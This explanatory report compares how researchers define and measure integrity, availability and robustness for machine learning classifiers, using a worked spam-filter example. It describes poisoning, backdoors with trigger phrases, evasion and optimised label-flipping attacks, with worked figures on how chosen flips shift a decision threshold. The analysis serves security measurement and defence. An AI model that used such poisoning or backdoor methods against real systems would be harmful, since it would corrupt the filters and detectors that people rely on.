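# Integrity, Availability and Robustness as Security Properties of Machine Learning Models, and How Each Is Measured

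## Security properties, classifiers and the ways a model can be attacked

Computer security protects information, and the systems that hold it, from people who have no right to read it, change it or cut others off from it. Engineers call these three protections confidentiality, integrity and availability, or together the security triad. Machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, has added robustness, which is roughly a model's capacity to keep working properly under attack or other disturbance. People who build and regulate machine learning models now apply integrity, availability and robustness to the models themselves, but they define the terms in competing ways and so measure different things.

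### The security triad in ordinary computing

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* sets the legal meaning of the three older terms for US federal agencies. Confidentiality means preserving the authorised limits on who may see information, integrity means guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it.

The *Security and Privacy* chapter of *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on building software around models, illustrates confidentiality, integrity and availability with an image-sharing website. A stranger who reads a private post violates confidentiality. Someone who posts a call for violence under another user's name violates integrity, even if no secrets leak. An attacker who floods the site with requests from thousands of hijacked computers until nobody can load a page violates availability, even though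 every post stays private and unaltered.

*An Introduction to Information Security* (Nieles, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2017), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides integrity into data integrity and system integrity, a distinction that matters a good deal for models. Data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorisation during storage, processing or transit. A system has integrity if it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation, deliberate or accidental. In a payroll program, the two usually occur together. If the program calculated wages correctly last month and nobody has touched the code or the records, it will very probably do so this month.

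This report does not discuss confidentiality further, because attacks that extract training data or parameters from a model have their own literature and measures. Confidentiality matters here only indirectly, because an attacker who has learned a model's inner workings can more easily make it fail.

### Classifiers, scores and decision boundaries

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or malicious and harmless software. In *SoK*, a survey of early research on attacks and defences, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write a model as a function *h*θ(*x*). The input *x* is a list of numbers called features, which for an email might be counts of particular words. The parameters θ are the numbers that determine how the features combine into an answer. A simple spam filter might have one parameter for each word, with a large value for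 "lottery" and a small one for "Tuesday".

During training, a learning algorithm receives examples with their correct answers, called labels, and adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the model's average error on those examples. Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed and the model computes answers for new inputs. Some systems keep learning from new data while in use, which gives an attacker repeated chances to influence them.

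Between training and use, developers test the model on a separate set of labelled examples. The share it gets right is its accuracy, or clean accuracy if no attacker has altered the test data. This number estimates the model's average accuracy on the population of inputs the test examples came from. It is a good guide to performance in use only if the inputs in use also come from that population.

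Many classifiers compute a score before they predict a class. In the two-class tests described in *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016), the score expresses how strongly the classifier favours the positive class, and the classifier predicts "positive" whenever the score exceeds a chosen value, the decision threshold. The inputs at which the prediction switches form the decision boundary. With a single score, the boundary is a point on a line. With two features it might be a line in a plane, and with thousands of features it is a surface with too many dimensions to draw.

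The boundary a model learns in training approximates the one its developers wanted, which is where a competent human judge would switch from one answer to the other. The model gives wrong answers wherever the two boundaries differ, and Kästner describes attacks on inputs as a search for those places.

### A spam filter with one score

A simple example is a spam filter that gives each message a single score. The scores of legitimate messages are normally distributed with a mean of −1, and those of spam with a mean of +1. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and half the messages are spam. The filter rejects every message that scores above 0 and delivers the rest.

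By convention the "positive" class is the one the test is looking for, so here a positive is spam. Every decision then has one of four outcomes. For 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, the expected counts are these:

| | Filter rejects the message | Filter delivers the message |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (1,000) | 841 true positives | 159 false negatives |
| Legitimate (1,000) | 159 false positives | 841 true negatives |

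A false negative is a hostile input that the filter accepts, and a false positive is a harmless input that it rejects. The threshold is one standard deviation above the average score for legitimate messages and one standard deviation below the average for spam. Both sets of scores are normally distributed, so the filter misclassifies 15.9% of the messages in each class.

Each rate is a count divided by the size of its class. The true positive rate is the share of spam that the filter catches, 84.1%, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses, 15.9%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that the filter rejects, 15.9%, and the true negative rate is the share that it delivers, 84.1%. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions across both classes, 1,682 out of 2,000, or 84.1%.

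Accuracy can mislead because it pools the results for spam and legitimate mail. If one message in a hundred is spam, a filter that delivers everything is 99% accurate but catches no spam. Its true positive rate of zero reveals the failure, because that rate does not depend on how much legitimate mail there is.

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. At +1 the filter rejects only 2.3% of legitimate mail but misses half the spam, and accuracy drops to 73.9%. At −1 the two error rates are swapped. A ROC curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number. With equal numbers of each kind of mail, 0 is the most accurate threshold, because a message with score *s* is e²ˢ times as likely to be spam as legitimate, which makes spam the more likely class only when *s* is above 0. A training program that minimised mistakes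 would settle on a threshold close to 0, given enough correctly labelled messages.

The errors that remain at that point occur because some legitimate messages and some spam get the same score. A filter that uses only this score cannot tell them apart, whatever the threshold.

### Three points of attack

An attacker can interfere with a model's training data, its learned parameters or the inputs it receives after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also lists control over the learning algorithm's source code, but most of the research concerns the first three.

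In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples, which corrupt the model when its developers train it. This often requires no break-in. If a mail provider retrains its filter on messages that users report as spam, a group of users can poison it by reporting a rival's newsletters. Kästner recounts a 2015 case in which an anti-virus company that collected virus files through a web portal alleged that a competitor had uploaded harmless files as viruses to make the company's product raise false alarms. How much an attacker can do depends partly on whether they can choose the labels of the poisoned examples or can only supply the content for someone else to label.

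Parameter tampering changes a model's stored values directly. Someone with access to the spam filter's settings could change the threshold from 0 to 3, and the filter would then deliver 97.7% of all spam. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the change. Vassilev and colleagues class this as "model poisoning" and see it mainly in supply chains, where a company installs a model that someone else has built, and in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. In federated learning, a malicious participant can send a harmful update.

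Evasion attacks change a model's inputs and leave its training data and parameters alone. Spammers, for example, misspell words that are common in spam and add words that are common in ordinary correspondence. If a few such edits lower a message's score from 0.8 to −0.1, the filter delivers it, even though the filter is working as designed. An input that someone has altered in this way, usually as little as possible, is called an adversarial example. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits that altered 4% of an image's features on average and produced the wrong digit of the attacker's choice 97% of the time.

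Some attacks require tampering with both the training data and later inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. To get spam past a filter, for example, the attacker usually first poisons the training data so that the model associates an odd footer phrase with legitimate mail, then puts that phrase in the spam. Tests on ordinary messages can easily miss the backdoor because those messages do not contain the phrase.

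### What the attacker knows

Attackers also differ in how much they know, which is separate from what they can change. For example, an attacker may be able to read every parameter of a filter but not alter any of them.

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture (the form of the function whose parameters are set during training). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between; the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, for instance. Nine years earlier, Papernot and colleagues called an attack white-box if the attacker had some information about the model or its training data, so the same experiment can be white-box under their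 definition and gray-box under the later one.

Knowing more about a model makes it easier to find a damaging input. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate which change to which feature moves the score fastest. Without them, the attacker has to experiment by changing a message slightly, checking whether the score falls, and keeping the change if it does. This takes longer if the filter returns only a verdict, not a score, and longer still if the operator limits the number of tries.

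White-box tests assume a very well-informed attacker, and researchers use them mainly to find out how bad the worst case is. The assumption is sometimes realistic, since a company that puts its model on customers' phones has to expect that someone will try to reverse-engineer it. But Kästner points out that real spammers have mostly worked by trial and error, and that essentially all the well-known sophisticated attacks on particular models came from academics showing what was feasible. A poor result in a white-box test is evidence of a weakness, but it does not show how likely anyone is to exploit that weakness.

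### Models without a specification

The definitions of integrity and availability were developed for systems whose correct behaviour had been, or could be, written down. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, programmers of ordinary software verify their code against requirements that state what the program should achieve. In machine learning, programmers supply examples of the behaviour they want and a formula that measures how far the model is from producing it, and the learning algorithm fits the model to the examples. A spam filter's examples establish how it should classify those particular messages, but no specification covers a message unlike any of them, and two reasonable people may disagree about whether a given newsletter is spam. Kästner traces most attacks specific to machine learning to fitting models to data "without having clear specifications".

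System integrity, as Nieles and colleagues define it, requires an intended function to compare with the actual one. A payroll program's intended function can be specified to the cent. The closest equivalent for the spam filter is a set of labelled messages and a general aim of keeping junk out of inboxes.

The other difficulty is that the filter misses 159 spam messages in every thousand even when nobody is attacking it, so a spam message in the inbox does not prove interference. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such errors from their taxonomy, which is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but measuring lost integrity requires separating the damage an attack causes from the errors the filter already made.

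Clean accuracy is a weak measure of a model's security. Papernot and colleagues stress that because it is an average, it can hide serious errors on rare kinds of input. A model could even score 100% and still fail on inputs that never occur naturally, which an attacker can send. In their analysis, most attacks work by making the training data differ from the data the model sees in use, which breaks the assumption behind the accuracy figure.

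Papernot and colleagues call availability "ill defined for a model in isolation", because it describes whether users can reach the service around the model. Yet a filter that rejected mail at random would be useless even if it answered promptly, and Kästner counts such a model as unavailable in practical terms. Whether the filter has lost availability or integrity depends on the definitions used.

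## Three accounts of integrity, availability and robustness

Researchers apply integrity, availability and robustness to machine learning models in three broad ways. In the error account, the type of attack depends on the mistakes it causes. An attack on integrity gets hostile inputs accepted, and an attack on availability causes so many mistakes that the model is useless. The protection account is closer to ordinary computer security. Integrity means that nobody has changed the model or its data without permission, and availability means timely, reliable access to a working model. In the behaviour account, all three properties describe how well a model keeps performing when something disturbs its data, parameters or inputs. The researchers do not use these labels themselves, and some combine two accounts without saying so.

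### The error account

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used the running example of an intrusion detection system, a program that monitors network traffic for signs of a break-in. They worried that an attacker might manipulate the system into permitting a particular intrusion, or degrade it so badly that the administrators had to switch it off.

They define an integrity attack as one that leads the classifier to accept intrusions as normal traffic, which makes them false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors, "both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable". They describe availability attacks as the broader class.

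Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by three independent features: the type of violation, whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished model, and whether the attacker targets one particular input or any input in a large class. Separating these features is a strength of the error account, because the account can then describe the harm without assuming a method. A spammer who poisons a filter and a spammer who misspells a few words both attack integrity, since both get spam delivered.

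Four years later, in *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) derived the definitions from two security goals. The integrity goal is to prevent attackers from reaching the system's assets, and the availability goal is to prevent them from interfering with normal operation. False negatives defeat the integrity goal because they let through malicious inputs that can do damage, while false positives tend to defeat the availability goal because the classifier itself rejects harmless inputs. Under the new definition, availability attacks cause a denial of service "usually via false positives", whereas the earlier paper required both false positives and false negatives.

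Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) then used both versions in one paper, which shares the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* with the NIST taxonomy. Their list of definitions repeats the 2006 wording, and the discussion just after it describes an availability violation as a denial of service in which the filter wrongly blocks harmless inputs. They also add privacy as a third kind of violation.

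The choice of definition affects how attacks on the spam filter are classified. If an attacker moves its threshold from 0 to −3, the filter rejects 97.7% of legitimate mail and lets almost no spam through. This is an availability attack by the 2010 definitions. The 2006 wording fits it poorly because there are almost no false negatives, even though the filter is unusable. If the attacker moves the threshold to +3 instead, the filter delivers nearly all mail, including spam. The 2010 definitions make this an integrity attack, but the filter is hardly better than none, so one could also call it unusable. The 2010 definitions give clearer answers because they assign each type of error to one property, while the 2006 wording preserves the intuition that a model with useless output is unavailable, whichever errors it makes.

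Tying integrity and availability to types of error was natural in intrusion and spam detection, where one of the two classes is hostile and the classifier controls access to something valuable. If the classifier admits an intruder, the intruder may alter files, and the protected network loses integrity. If it blocks legitimate users, the network loses availability for them. Both words are used here in their ordinary sense, to describe the protected system. The error account applies them to the classifier instead.

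An attack on availability can achieve the same result as an attack on integrity. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages containing a dictionary's worth of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, ordinary words raise a message's spam score, and the filter starts to filter out legitimate mail. The researchers added attack messages to an initial training set of 10,000 messages, up to a tenth of the data, and found the attack highly effective even at small percentages. They argue that a user who keeps losing real mail will probably switch the filter off and then see the spammer's advertisements.

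Huang and colleagues also describe poisoning a detector of unusual network traffic. The attacker added traffic while the detector was learning what normal traffic looked like, which made it miss a later denial-of-service attack. Huang and colleagues classify the poisoning as an integrity attack because it causes false negatives, even though the denial-of-service attack targets the network's availability.

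The account is much harder to apply where no class is hostile. A program that reads handwritten digits has ten classes, and mistaking a 4 for a 9 counts as a false negative or a false positive only once someone decides which digit to treat as the threat. Barreno and colleagues limited their 2010 analysis to two classes and acknowledged that extending it "is not straightforward". They defended the limit by arguing that most security systems make one fundamental distinction in practice, such as between mail the user will never see and all other mail.

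Robustness has a minor role in this account. The 2006 paper lists it among the defences and proposes to increase it by regularisation, a training technique that penalises complicated models so that the exact training data have less influence. Robustness is whatever makes it harder for an attacker to violate integrity or availability.

### The protection account

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) adapts STRIDE, a Microsoft method for listing the threats to a system, for security practitioners who have to deal with machine learning. The name stands for six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each threat violates one security property. For example, tampering violates integrity, and denial of service violates availability.

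They define integrity as meaning that unauthorised third parties cannot change, or add to, the information a model uses or generates at any point in its life cycle. A model has availability if, given inputs, it computes "useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise". Their other four properties are authenticity, confidentiality, non-repudiation (nobody can deny that the model generated its output) and authorisation. They do not list robustness.

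The life cycle covers much more than training examples and parameters. For example, developers often stop training once the model's errors on a separate validation set rise too far. Mauri and Damiani point out that changing a single validation example may cause a spurious rise and end training early. An attacker who did this would violate integrity without altering any training label or stored parameter.

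The best argument for this account is that it shows an engineer where to put a safeguard. Mauri and Damiani apply it to a model that predicts equipment failures for a solar energy company. Cards at the power stations sign the sensor readings and send them to the company's own platform, which adds labels and passes the data on for training. The signatures would reveal false readings inserted by an outsider, so the engineer can rule out that threat. They would not reveal flipped labels, because the platform adds the labels after the cards sign the readings. A definition based on wrong predictions could reveal a problem with the trained model, but it would not show that the labels were unprotected.

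The account also works for models that have no specification. An engineer can check whether a file has changed by comparing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that will almost certainly differ if any part of the file does, without deciding how the model should classify a difficult newsletter. The spam filter's everyday mistakes also do not count against its integrity.

To measure availability as Mauri and Damiani define it, the engineer again needs to know what the model should have done, because the definition depends on the quality of the outputs. In a longer version of the work, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), they explain that outputs should reflect the model's intended purpose, "and thus the learnt boundary is essentially correct". That is a much higher standard than being better than random noise. A filter with its threshold at +3 gives the same score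 the same verdict every time, and the few messages it rejects are nearly all spam, so its output is not noise. Its boundary is still far from the correct one.

The effects of an attack also matter when Mauri and Damiani sort known attacks. Their 2021 paper describes backdoors as attacks on integrity. An attack that adds random training samples until the model can no longer compute anything meaningful counts as an attack on availability. But their definition of integrity forbids adding samples without permission, and the same table lists only authenticity and integrity as the properties that labelled data needs. An attacker who ruins a model by adding samples has surely violated both integrity and availability, and the paper names the one in which the damage becomes visible.

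### How the NIST taxonomy combines two accounts

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy takes its two main definitions from different traditions. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's ability to obtain "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. This definition belongs to the protection account and nearly matches the wording of the U.S. Code. They define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce the predictions the attacker wants. This definition concerns wrong outputs, whether or not anyone has changed the model or its data without permission. It broadens the error account's definition and applies to a ten-class digit classifier as well as to a spam filter.

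There are good reasons for mixing the two accounts. Under the protection account alone, Vassilev and colleagues could not have classed evasion as an integrity violation, because the attacker does not change the model. The error account alone would have excluded energy-latency attacks, which slow a model down and increase its power consumption without necessarily causing mistakes. Combining the accounts lets the taxonomy cover both kinds of attack, but its two definitions then describe different kinds of things.

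For poisoning, however, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish integrity from availability mostly by how widely the damage spreads. Availability poisoning typically degrades a model on all inputs, whereas targeted poisoning and backdoors violate integrity on a small set of them. Barreno and colleagues treated breadth as a separate question, so the same attack can fall into opposite categories under the two schemes.

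Suppose a merchant poisons a customer's spam filter so that it blocks one particular email from a competitor. The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues would class this as a targeted availability attack because the filter rejects a harmless message. The NIST taxonomy would class it as targeted poisoning, which is an integrity violation. The classifications are reversed for an attack on detectors that protect industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, and an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses real attacks. The NIST taxonomy discusses this under availability poisoning, whereas the 2010 paper would put it under integrity because missed attacks are false negatives.

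The NIST taxonomy returns to the protection account's sense of integrity when it discusses remedies. Vassilev and colleagues recommend "provenance and integrity attestation" for datasets, meaning evidence of where the data came from and that nobody has altered it since. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides by the NIST taxonomy's lead author, describes integrity violations as causing incorrect model output but later recommends using cryptographic hashes to check the integrity of models and datasets.

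A hash check is worthwhile, but it detects only some of the violations that NIST's definition covers. It would detect that someone had replaced a model file after the publisher computed the hash. It would miss a backdoor that the supplier had built in before then. It would also miss a spammer's misspelled word, which leaves the model file unchanged. A company that takes "integrity" to mean the same thing in both places could easily overestimate its protection.

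Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" to mean the ability of machine learning systems to withstand attacks on their security and privacy. They do not include the term in their glossary or list loss of robustness as a kind of violation.

### The behaviour account

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks on training data, defines all three properties by how the model functions. Its co-author Damiani also published a quite different definition of integrity at about the same time.

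The definitions appear under the heading of security and reliability requirements, and the approach resembles requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that settles what a system must do and how well it must do it. A requirement that a mail server handle a thousand messages a second is useful because someone can test it. Ramirez and colleagues similarly associate each property with a threat and propose ways to quantify it:

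| Property | Definition, in brief | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model functions according to specified norms, in an understandable and predictable way | Flipped labels; share of parameters that the attack affects |
| Availability | The model performs as expected when radical disturbances affect its input data | State of the decision boundary; accuracy |
| Robustness | The model carries on in a desirable way despite disturbances to its input data | Distance from the last best version; ROC curve and AUC |

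The behaviour account is most persuasive where nobody can control the data. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a smart city, whose systems collect data from smartphones and many other sensors. An operator cannot vouch for every contributor, so a rule against unauthorised changes offers limited help, but the operator can still test how the model performs when some of the data is bad. The result matters whether an attacker or a broken sensor caused the bad data, and the test does not require one of the classes to be hostile.

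The individual definitions are less convincing than the general idea, starting with the measure for integrity. Ramirez and colleagues describe it as "the number of inputs representing label-flipping" and, in the same sentence, as the ratio of the model's parameters that an attack affects, which is a different quantity. Someone who changes the spam filter's threshold from 0 to 3 flips no labels but affects its only parameter, so the ratio is 100%. If an attacker flips a few labels and retraining moves the threshold from 0 to 0.01, the ratio is again 100%, though the filter classifies hardly any messages differently.

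The definition is about whether the model functions according to its norms, and neither quantity measures that. Both measure how much someone has interfered with the data or the model, and on the protection account, integrity excludes such interference. The number of flipped labels could still be a useful proxy if it reliably predicted the damage, but the definition gives no evidence that it does.

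The definition is also hard to meet. It presupposes norms that most classifiers lack, and large neural networks can be very difficult to understand. Taken literally, it implies that such models lack integrity even before an attack.

Ramirez and colleagues define availability and robustness as nearly the same property. Both describe a model that keeps working as its owners want after something disturbs the distribution of its inputs. The main difference is that availability concerns "radical perturbations", though they do not specify how severe a perturbation must be to count as radical. The definition of availability also mentions unexpected conditions, while the entry for robustness mentions disturbances that an attacker may have crafted on purpose. This does not separate the two properties, because the example of lost availability is also a deliberate attack, in which someone injects a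 growing share of poisoned samples until the decision boundary breaks down.

If severity is the only difference, availability is robustness to large disturbances. The proposed measures do not reflect this difference. Accuracy appears under availability and AUC under robustness, but a tester can compute both from the same scores on the same test messages, after a disturbance of any size. Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work for the properties and for the idea of quantifying them, but do not explain why they assign each measure to a particular property.

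It is also somewhat unclear which data the disturbance affects. Both definitions refer to the input distribution, which usually means the data a finished model receives, but the attacks in the examples poison the training data. A model might cope well with bad training data but badly with altered inputs, or the other way round, so a single robustness result could hide an important difference.

For most of the survey, Ramirez and colleagues use a simpler test, judging a poisoning attack by how far the model's accuracy falls. They describe such attacks as compromising the model's integrity, which they treat as the most important of the three properties because nearly all reviews of poisoning discuss it. Vassilev and colleagues would call a general collapse in accuracy an availability breakdown. Findings about "integrity" in the two documents may therefore refer to different kinds of damage.

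### Three attacks, classified three ways

The differences are easiest to see when all three accounts have to classify the same attacks on the spam filter.

In the first attack, someone poisons the training data to plant the footer-phrase backdoor, and the filter treats all other mail as before.

In the second case, someone swaps most of the training labels in both classes. If the learning algorithm can choose which side of the threshold to reject, the retrained filter rejects messages with low scores and delivers those with high scores. Out of 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, it rejects 841 of the legitimate ones and delivers 841 of the spam.

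In the third, a spammer evades an untouched filter by editing a message until its score falls below 0.

| Attack | Error account | Protection account | Behaviour account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored filter | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity, and arguably robustness |
| Filter ruined by bad labels | Availability | Integrity and availability | All three |
| Intact filter, altered message | Integrity | Neither | Robustness, and arguably integrity |

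All three accounts class the backdoor as a loss of integrity, but for different reasons. On the error account, the reason is that spam gets through. The 2010 definitions would class the same technique as an attack on availability if the phrase made the filter block legitimate mail instead. On the protection account, the reason is that the training data was changed without authorisation, whatever the trigger does. On the behaviour account, it is that the filter departs from its norms whenever the phrase appears. Ramirez and colleagues also hold that training on poisoned samples harms robustness, although a ROC curve computed from ordinary mail might not change.

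Under the protection account, whether poisoning is an unauthorised change depends on how the poisoned data got in. An attacker who files false spam reports is using a channel that the mail provider opened to its users, so the change is unauthorised only if permission to report doesn't cover false reports. The provider presumably did not intend to allow them, but its access controls would not register a violation.

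The swapped labels make the filter useless, which on the error account is a failure of availability. On the protection account, integrity fails as soon as someone changes the labels, even if the provider notices and never retrains the filter. Availability fails after retraining, but only because the outputs are no longer useful. They are still easy to distinguish from random noise, since a user who reversed every verdict would be right 84.1% of the time. Ramirez and colleagues' measures would also give conflicting results, because the decision boundary is still at 0, with its two sides exchanged, but accuracy has dropped to 15.9%.

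The accounts differ most on the altered message. Barreno and colleagues would class it as an ordinary integrity attack. On the protection account, it does not violate integrity, because the filter's parameters are as its owner left them and the spammer was entitled to word the message however they liked. Mauri and Damiani's 2021 paper treats this kind of case unevenly. It describes attacks that alter raw data to get a desired response from a model in use, but it lists integrity among the properties that raw data needs only in its solar energy example, not in its general table. On the behaviour account, the filter lacks robustness because it failed to withstand a small disturbance. Delivering spam could also be said to break the filter's norms and so count against its integrity, but both proposed integrity measures would be zero, because the spammer flipped no labels and affected no parameters.

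Vassilev and colleagues would classify the backdoor and the altered message as integrity violations and the swapped labels as an availability breakdown. All three classifications are the same as under the error account, even though their taxonomy's definition of availability comes from the protection account.

### What remains in dispute

A central disagreement is whether integrity belongs to the stored model or to its behaviour. Saving a model in a less precise number format may change every parameter slightly without changing any of its decisions on a test set. The file's hash would change in that case, but it would stay the same when an altered message fools an untouched model. Supporters of the error account can reply that people don't install a spam filter to keep a file unchanged. Supporters of the protection account can answer that an engineer can verify that a file is unchanged without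 knowing the right answer to every input. Both points are correct, which suggests that the two sides are using the same name for different safeguards.

A model's availability can depend on whether a wrong answer counts as service. A filter that replies instantly but incorrectly is unavailable if its service is to give usable answers. If its service is only to give answers, the filter is available and its errors are a failure of some other property. NIST's phrase "timely and reliable access" fits either reading, because "reliable" could describe the connection or the answer.

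The accounts also disagree about whether a violation requires an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues limit both their definitions to deliberate interference, and Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity depends on authorisation. Ramirez and colleagues allow for unexpected conditions as well as attacks. Suppose a careless employee mislabels exactly the messages that a saboteur would have chosen. A filter trained on the employee's labels could have the same parameters as one trained on the saboteur's. If integrity depends on who changed the labels and whether they had permission, no test of the finished filter can measure it, and the provider needs records of who did what. If integrity depends only on the filter's behaviour, a test can measure it but cannot distinguish sabotage from carelessness.

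Researchers disagree about whether robustness is a third property. Ramirez and colleagues propose that it is something a model has in addition to integrity and availability. Barreno and colleagues use the word in a way that is closer to a second view, in which robustness is the degree to which integrity and availability survive an attack. On this second view, calling a model robust means little without stating which property survives and the attack strength, which is the limit the tester places on the attacker. For example, a spam filter might keep its false negative rate below 20% when a spammer may change two words in a message, but fail badly when the spammer may change ten.

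## Label flipping: whether the share of changed labels measures lost integrity

The first measure of integrity that Ramirez and colleagues propose is a count of flipped labels. In label flipping, a form of poisoning, the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not their features, for instance by marking spam as legitimate mail. The flip rate is the share of training labels that the attacker changes, so changing 200 labels out of 2,000 gives a flip rate of 10%.

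### The case for the flip rate

The flip rate is easy to compute by comparing the original labels with the altered ones, and it requires no test data or specification. It also suits the protection account, because it measures the share of labels that somebody changed without permission.

Researchers can also use the flip rate to compare attacks that change the same share of labels. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) assigned a weight to flipping each label and limited the attacker's total. In their experiments every label had the same weight, so the limit was a number of flips, and they could ask which flips within that limit did the most harm.

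If integrity is a property of the model's behaviour, however, the flip rate is only a proxy for it, and a good one only if attacks with the same flip rate do roughly the same damage.

### Why random flips can leave the boundary in place

Suppose someone flips each label of the spam filter's training data with the same probability *r*, whatever the message contains. Let *p* be the chance that a message with a given score really is spam. After the flipping, such a message has a spam label in two cases. Either it is spam and kept its label, which has probability (1 − *r*)*p*, or it is legitimate and lost its label, which has probability *r*(1 − *p*). The total is

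(1 − 2*r*)*p* + *r*.

A training program that minimises mistakes rejects messages wherever this total exceeds 1/2. Subtracting *r* from both sides gives (1 − 2*r*)*p* > (1 − 2*r*)/2. If *r* is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2*r* is positive and cancels, which leaves *p* > 1/2. This is the same rule as before the attack, so the ideal boundary does not move, whether the flip rate is 1% or 40%.

The flips do make the boundary harder to find. If 70% of the messages with a certain score are spam, 66% of them have spam labels at a flip rate of 10%, and only 54% at a flip rate of 40%. Spam is still the majority label, but its margin over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2*r*, where *r* is the flip rate. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the program needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*r*)² times as much data to detect the difference equally well, or 1.6 times as much at 10% and 25 times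 as much at 40%.

The derivation therefore assumes plenty of data, a model that can represent the ideal boundary, and flips that don't depend on a message's class or content. An attacker can easily violate the last assumption.

### Three ways to flip a tenth of the labels

Suppose an attacker flips 200 labels in a training set of 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. The table shows the expected result for three ways of choosing those labels, assuming the training program picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the labels it receives.

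| Labels flipped | New threshold | False negatives | False positives | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 100 from each class, at random | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 200 spam labels, at random | 0.26 | 22.8% | 10.5% | 83.4% |
| The 200 spam labels with scores from about 1.02 to 1.55 | 1.55 | 70.9% | 0.5% | 64.3% |

The first attack is the symmetric case, and the threshold does not move.

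The second attack relabels a fifth of the spam as legitimate and leaves the labels on legitimate mail unchanged. A message that is spam with probability *p* now has a spam label with probability 0.8*p*, which reaches 1/2 when *p* is 0.625. Spam is then 5/3 times as likely as legitimate mail. That ratio is e²ˢ at a score of *s*, so the threshold moves to half the natural logarithm of 5/3, or about 0.26. The filter now misses 228 of every thousand spam messages, up from 159. Accuracy barely changes, because the filter also blocks fewer legitimate messages.

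The third attacker does more damage with the same number of flipped labels. Before the attack, about 550 spam messages and 153 legitimate ones score between 0 and 1.55, so delivering everything in that range would produce far more mistakes than rejecting it. Flipping the 200 spam labels at the top of the range leaves 350 spam labels and 353 legitimate ones. Delivering the whole range now produces three fewer mistakes than rejecting it, according to the changed labels, so the training program moves the threshold to 1.55 and the filter misses most spam. The attack exploits the fact that the program only counts mistakes. A program that also weighed how bad each mistake was would react differently.

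All three attacks have a flip rate of 10%. If we measure lost integrity by error, the first does no harm, the second is a moderate attack and the third is a severe one.

### Choosing labels to do the most damage

Finding the worst set of flips is a two-level problem, because the attacker can judge a set only by working out what model the defender would train on it. The attacker chooses the labels at the upper level, and the defender trains on them as usual at the lower level. Xiao and colleagues describe this as maximising the trained classifier's loss on test data, subject to that classifier minimising loss on the altered training data.

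Checking every combination of labels to flip is impractical for all but tiny training sets. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao and colleagues abandoned an exhaustive search of that size after running a 12-core workstation for a month.

Early work on label flipping concentrated on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a wide margin. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) began this work in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, with spam filtering and intrusion detection in mind. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), they tried both random and chosen flips and found that chosen flips could poison even learners designed to be robust.

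Xiao and colleagues then developed a faster attack. It looks for altered labels that the original classifier would consider badly wrong but that a newly trained classifier could fit well, which pulls the boundary away from its proper place. They compared it with random flips and with two simple strategies, flipping the examples nearest the boundary or those furthest from it. In a first test they trained on 100 artificial points, flipped 20 labels and measured the error on 800 untouched points:

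| Data and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pattern, straight boundary | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight pattern, flexible boundary | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved pattern, straight boundary | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved pattern, flexible boundary | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

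Every attack in the table flips 20% of the labels, but the errors in the last row range from 9.4% to 40.8%. Random flips mostly had mild effects, as the derivation would suggest, although they nearly doubled the error in that row. A flexible classifier trained on only 100 examples can bend its boundary to fit some of the wrong labels.

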